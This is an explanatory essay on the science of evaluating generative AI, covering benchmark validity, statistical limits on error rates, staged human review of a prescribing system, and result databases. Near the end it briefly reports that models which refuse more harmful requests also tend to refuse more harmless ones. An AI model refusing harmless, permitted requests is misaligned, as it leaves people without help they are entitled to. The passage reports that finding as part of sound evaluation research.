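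Some checks are rare or go unreported even where the need for them seems high. One in six American adults asks a chatbot about health every month, but few studies test chatbots with members of the public. A 2023 study cited by Eriksson and colleagues compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they needed from AI and found none for the tasks clinicians wanted most urgently. Browser agents act with more autonomy than most chat agents and read web pages that strangers may have tampered with, yet less safety information about them is public. For browser agents, 60 percent of the safety fields are empty, compared with 44 percent for chat agents.

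Heavy use for one purpose also doesn't justify leaving a system's other uses untested. Suppose 90 percent of a chatbot's conversations are about drafting and 10 percent are about health. Evaluators have run 3,000 trials on drafting without a failure, and no trials on health. By the rule of three, the failure rate for drafting is at most about 0.1 percent, but the rate for health could be anything up to 100 percent. Weighted by traffic, the upper limit for the whole service is about 10 percent.

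If the evaluators had run 300 of those trials on health instead and also seen no failures, the limit would be 0.11 percent for drafting and 1 percent for health. The weighted limit would fall to about 0.2 percent. Drafting would still get nine times as many trials as health, in line with its share of the traffic. The case for moving trials to health would be stronger if health were given more weight for the harm a wrong answer could do.

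## What a broader science of evaluation would need

More tests of neglected uses, such as asking a general chatbot health questions, help only if they measure something that matters to users. Most proposals for reform therefore start with how to build a good test, and several borrow from fields that have faced this problem for longer.

### Lessons from car safety

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws three lessons from industries such as transport, aerospace and medicine. Measures should reflect how a product performs in real use, testers should keep revising them, and lasting institutions should run the tests and set standards.

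The car industry first blamed accidents on drivers, and the remedies were driving lessons, licences and drunk-driving laws. Accidents kept increasing, so attention turned to seat belts and "crashworthiness", or how well a car protects people in a crash, which made manufacturers partly responsible. In Europe, the idea later grew to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. In the United States, a 1966 law led to the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. By the early 1980s, its monitoring and enforcement had resulted in the recall of millions of vehicles and tyres.

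The agency estimated in 2015 that 613,501 lives had been saved between 1960 and 2012. We can't attribute all of them to testing, since the count starts six years before the law and a seat belt works whether or not anyone has crash-tested the car. But a regulator can't enforce a safety standard without a way to test for it.

The change from blaming drivers to testing cars has a parallel in AI. In the British study of medical chatbots, users often left out relevant symptoms. By the early standard for cars, the users were at fault, but by the later one, the chatbot should have asked for the missing symptoms, and testers should check whether it does.

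The parallel is weaker for general-purpose systems. A car has one main use, while people use chatbots for almost anything. A chatbot may also answer the same question differently each time. Weidinger and colleagues accept that nobody can test every use. They suggest starting with the riskiest uses, such as medicine and law, or with the most vulnerable people, which amounts to weighting coverage by harm.

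They also recommend reporting systems like the one for vaccines in the United States. Reports to that system helped reveal cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and officials changed their dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Health officials know roughly how many doses people have received, so they can calculate a rate from the reports. Nobody can yet calculate a rate for invented citations in court, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI.

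### From "helpful legal advice" to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social-science measurement. Political scientists can't observe democracy directly, so they have to define it and decide which observable facts count as signs of it. Wallach and colleagues separate four levels: a broad idea, a precise definition, an instrument and the resulting measurements. They complain that AI researchers often go straight from the broad idea to the instrument without a precise definition. Two popular tests of stereotyping, for example, define a stereotype so loosely that the paid annotators had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counted as a stereotype.

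In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) add that an evaluator must specify the amount, the cases and the population as well as the concept. For example, a legal aid office might want to measure the share of helpful advice in a chatbot's replies to tenants in one state who have received an eviction notice. The table works through this example at each of the four levels, using invented numbers.

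| Level | Helpful legal advice for tenants facing eviction |
|---|---|
| Broad idea | Advice that is correct, complete, clear, affordable to follow or likely to lead to a good result |
| Definition | The tenant learns the deadline, the next step and where to get free help, and the reply has no error that could cost them a legal right |
| Instrument | Tenants read the reply and answer three questions about it, and a housing lawyer marks serious errors. A reply must pass on all four points |
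| Score | 260 of 400 randomly chosen replies pass, or 65%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points |

Separating the levels makes disagreements easier to settle. If a tenants' group objects that the definition ignores whether people can afford the next step, the dispute is about the definition, and a larger sample won't settle it. If two housing lawyers mark different errors in the same reply, the instrument needs to be improved. The definition can also change the result a lot. Models explain civil law better than they direct people to local services, so the same replies would probably score higher if the definition left out free help.

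A score applies only to the population sampled. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to know how often its search assistant produces stereotypes in ordinary use. If the company takes its sample from red-teaming, it will greatly overestimate the rate.

Wallach and colleagues then list seven ways to question a measurement. One is to ask whether it predicts something outside the test. For instance, tenants who received passing replies should respond to the court on time more often than tenants who didn't. Another is to ask whether it differs from measures of other things, since a score that mostly tracks the length of the reply isn't measuring helpfulness. A third is to ask what consequences follow from using it. If the office counted only the questions the chatbot answered, a developer could raise the score by making the chatbot decline the hard ones.

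People without technical training can take part in the debate over the definition, which is probably the framework's greatest practical advantage. Few tenants could find a fault in scoring software, but they can judge whether the four points are the right ones. The legal aid office still can't use the framework to determine whether 65 percent is good enough. Wallach and colleagues also offer no evidence that tests built this way predict real results better than other tests do. They agree that persuading AI researchers to adopt the framework would be a lot of work.

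### How 445 benchmarks define what they measure

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often researchers take such steps. (Bean also led the British chatbot study.) They used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from leading conferences to 445 that each introduced a benchmark for language models, then had 29 experts review them.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
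|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Has a definition that is widely agreed | about 41% |
| Presents evidence that the test is valid | 53.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or uses statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The 41 percent combines two of the review's figures: 78.2 percent of the benchmarks had a definition, and 52.2 percent of those definitions were widely agreed. The other definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Without an estimate of uncertainty, a reader can't tell whether a half-point lead like the one at the top of the LegalBench leaderboard reflects a real difference.

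Convenient sources can also distort a test. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how it handles larger numbers. About 39 percent of the benchmarks took at least some of their tasks from readily available material.

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. But statistical testing could be common only if the reviewers were wrong about a great many papers.

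A test's validity depends on what people claim its scores show. The review finds GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, but finds the case weaker for treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. Some benchmarks could therefore become more valid if their users made narrower claims.

### Measuring the change in what a person can do

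Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, want evaluators to measure what happens to the person instead of grading the system's output. They define utility as what a person can do after using an AI system minus what they could do before:

$$U(u, G, y, D, t) = C_{\text{after}}(u, G, y, D, t) - C_{\text{before}}(u, G, D, t)$$

Here $u$ is the person, $G$ the goal, $y$ the AI system, $D$ the setting and $t$ the time of measurement. $C$ is a list of measures, such as decision quality and how much the person remembers, so $U$ is also a list. "Before" can mean the person's ability before they first used the system, or their ability without it at the same later date.

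The choice of comparison can reverse the result. Suppose a programmer can fix 10 of 20 bugs before getting an AI assistant. Six months later, she fixes 15 with the assistant and 8 without it. She fixes 7 more bugs with the assistant than without it, but 2 fewer on her own than she did six months earlier. A test of the assistant's code would not measure either difference.

The formula also leaves out how she would have developed without the assistant. If similar programmers who never had one went from 10 bugs to 12 in the same six months, the assistant has reduced her skill by 4 bugs, not the 2 the formula gives. Mondal and Bhardwaj call for comparisons between people with and without AI. These are essential because subtracting "before" from "after" can't separate the system's effect from everything else that happened in between.

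Such studies have to be large. By a standard approximation, detecting a rise in people's success rate from 50 to 55 percent takes about 1,600 people in each of two groups. If five kinds of user have different needs, Mondal and Bhardwaj's approach would require testing each kind separately, which takes about 16,000 people. Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest using simulated users to estimate long-term effects within days, but only after checking the simulations against data from real people. That check matters because the simulated patients in the British study did far better than the human ones.

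The paper supports the change with 28 examples (it also gives the number as 25 and 24) in which a system did well on its usual measure but not on something that mattered more. Nine come from education, nine from healthcare, six from software and four from law and civil rights. In one, a program chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. At the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients, because cost was a poor measure of need. In other examples, the benefits may not last. Mental-health chatbots, for instance, had good results after two or three weeks, but the evidence for later benefits is weak.

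The examples show that this can happen, but not how often, because Mondal and Bhardwaj picked cases where the usual measure fell short. At least ten involve older technology rather than generative AI, and a few are concerns rather than findings. The paper is also inconsistent about a widely used program for detecting sepsis. The main text reports that it missed 67 percent of cases, while the table of examples describes its performance in outside testing as "high or reasonable".

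### Predicting results on untested tasks

However good the tests become, nobody can run millions of them, so evaluators have to predict results on untested tasks from results on tested ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt at this so far. *Nature* published it in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*.

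The team wrote 18 scales to rate what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, or understanding what other people think. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and 15 models answered the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 2 on one scale will probably fail a question that demands 4 on that scale, even if its other abilities exceed the question's other demands.

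Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple statistical program to predict from these ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly. They compared it with a language model trained to make the same prediction from the text of the question. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor assigns a higher probability of success to a question the tested model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

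| Questions to predict | From the ratings | From the text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings hold up better as the questions become less familiar, which matters for untested tasks. But prediction was worse for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1. Its prediction score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, partly because the collection had few questions hard enough for o1 to fail.

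Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 that the 2025 version of the paper reports for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which isn't a percentage of correct predictions. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because o1 answered 84 percent of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted success would be 84 percent accurate without identifying any of the questions o1 got wrong.

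Rated demands also offer a new way to measure coverage. With 18 scales and six levels each, there are about 100 trillion possible combinations of demands, far too many to test. But Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted results nearly as well as all 18. Six scales have 46,656 combinations, and an evaluator could list the ones that have no questions to see where to write new tests. In the team's collection, most benchmarks required no understanding of other people, a gap that also appeared in the count of agent benchmarks.

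Prediction can't replace tests for rare and serious failures. On new benchmarks, the predicted success rates were off by 3.7 percentage points on average, so the method can't distinguish a system that fails once in 1,000 cases from one that fails once in 100. The method also predicts whether an answer will be correct, not whether a model will do something harmful, though Zhou and colleagues suggest that others could add scales for safety.

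Agents are harder to predict than models. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies similar ratings to jobs, but its profiles cover only the model, not the tools and instructions that are also part of an agent. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts the success of coding agents from both the model and the software around it, then uses the prediction to choose which tasks to run first on a new agent. Choosing tasks this way helped most when the evaluator could run only a few, and it made little difference by about 40 tasks. A good prediction may therefore save an evaluator a few dozen runs, but it doesn't replace testing the agent.

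### Shared databases of results

These methods need a record of how each model did on each question, but developers usually publish only a total. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group, is trying to fill this gap with Every Eval Ever, a project that collects results from many contributors in a standard form, along with the conditions of each test. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) call for more such efforts. They have also published their own answers and scores from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, so other researchers don't have to repeat the roughly 1,050 hours of work on powerful graphics processors needed to produce them.

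Medicine could benefit most from reporting results for each question. Many of its thousands of studies are too small to show much on their own, but a thousand studies with 20 questions each would together provide 20,000 results. Pooling only the studies' totals can mislead, as it did in eye medicine, where the older GPT-3.5 came out ahead of GPT-4. With results for each question, a reviewer could compare the two models on the questions both answered.

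The database also has to record the conditions of each test. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings of models with HELM's on 14 benchmarks. On ten, the rankings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On the other four, where models had to write an answer that exactly matched a label, the average was only 0.25, probably because HELM had shown the models examples first. Only three models were in both sets, so these figures are rough, but they show how easily a database could mix results that aren't comparable.

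A database will also reflect its contributors' biases, since companies can submit their good results and withhold the rest. When test questions have to stay private, contributors could still publish the scores and test conditions.

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose another database to record what happens after organisations start using AI. Descriptions of each case would be public, but access to outcome data would be restricted. Hospitals and firms would have less reason than researchers to contribute, because their entries would document their own failures. Vaccine reporting works partly because health providers must report.

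### Checking prescriptions in stages

Some checks are possible only once a system is in use, and supervision can be reduced as evidence builds up. Suppose a state lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample of 50. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

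The next table applies the rule of three, on the assumption that the physician finds no errors.

| Stage | Cases checked so far without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | 100 | 3% |
| Review afterwards | 500 | 0.6% |
| One weekly sample | 50 | 6% |
| A year of weekly samples | 2,600 | 0.12% |

In the first stage, the physician can stop a wrong prescription before anyone uses it, but in the second, some patients may already have applied the cream. Loosening supervision while the error rate could still be 3 percent is reasonable for acne creams, because most mistakes would do little harm, but it would be reckless for blood thinners.

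The limits hold only if the system stays the same and later patients resemble earlier ones. Suppose 2 percent of patients are pregnant, which makes some acne creams unsuitable. Only about 10 of the first 500 patients would be pregnant, and even if all 10 of their prescriptions were correct, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 26 percent. The reviewer could keep checking all prescriptions for pregnant patients after other patients move to the next stage.

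Weekly samples are better at catching a sudden change than at proving that errors are rare. If an update raised the error rate to 2 percent, one week's sample of 50 would miss the change 36 percent of the time, and two weeks of samples would miss it 13 percent of the time. Larger samples after each update would catch such changes sooner.

All of this assumes that the physician notices errors. In the trial with skin cases, a model's mistakes misled doctors who saw its answers. To measure how often that happens, some reviewers could choose a treatment before they see the system's choice.

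### When more tests add false assurance

A critic of wider coverage could argue that bad tests are worse than none. If a test doesn't measure what its name suggests, buyers and regulators may assume the property has been tested and stop looking for a better test.

Desai and colleagues provide the best evidence for this concern. They checked whether benchmarks with the same label rank models in a similar order, after leaving out eight that had saturated or had formatting problems. Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly agreed, but those with different labels agreed about as well as those with the same label. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed weakly or not at all. The scoring method sometimes mattered more than the subject. In a comparison of tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, grading by a language model was a better predictor of similar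 rankings than a shared label.

BBQ, one of the benchmarks, supplied most of the bias questions in the European comparison of public tests with severe risks. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers publish with a new commercial model.

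Weak agreement doesn't prove that the safety tests are bad. A model can treat men and women equally and still stereotype religious groups, so two sound tests of bias may produce different rankings, as Desai and colleagues point out. They didn't separate out general ability, which could make unrelated tests agree. Wallach co-wrote this study as well as the papers by Weidinger and by Chouldechova and their colleagues, so the four don't independently support the importance of validity.

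The number of tests means little on its own. Suppose 80 percent of models are acceptable, and a test passes 90 percent of acceptable models and also 90 percent of unacceptable ones. A model that passes one such test, or five, still has an 80 percent chance of being acceptable. If a test instead passes 90 percent of acceptable models but only 30 percent of unacceptable ones, passing that one test raises the chance to 92 percent.

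Running fewer tests would make bad ones harder to find. Desai and colleagues could discover the problem with BBQ only because they had run the same models on it and on other tests of bias. Their comparison also removed doubts about some tests. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too, so the benchmarks for these two behaviours should rank models in nearly opposite orders, and they did.

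A count of coverage can guard against false assurance by recording the evidence that supports each test and leaving an item open until some exists. For bias, developers could start by publishing the BBQ bias score, which they already have but report less often than accuracy. Publishing it would take almost no effort, though someone would first have to check whether it measures bias any better than accuracy does.
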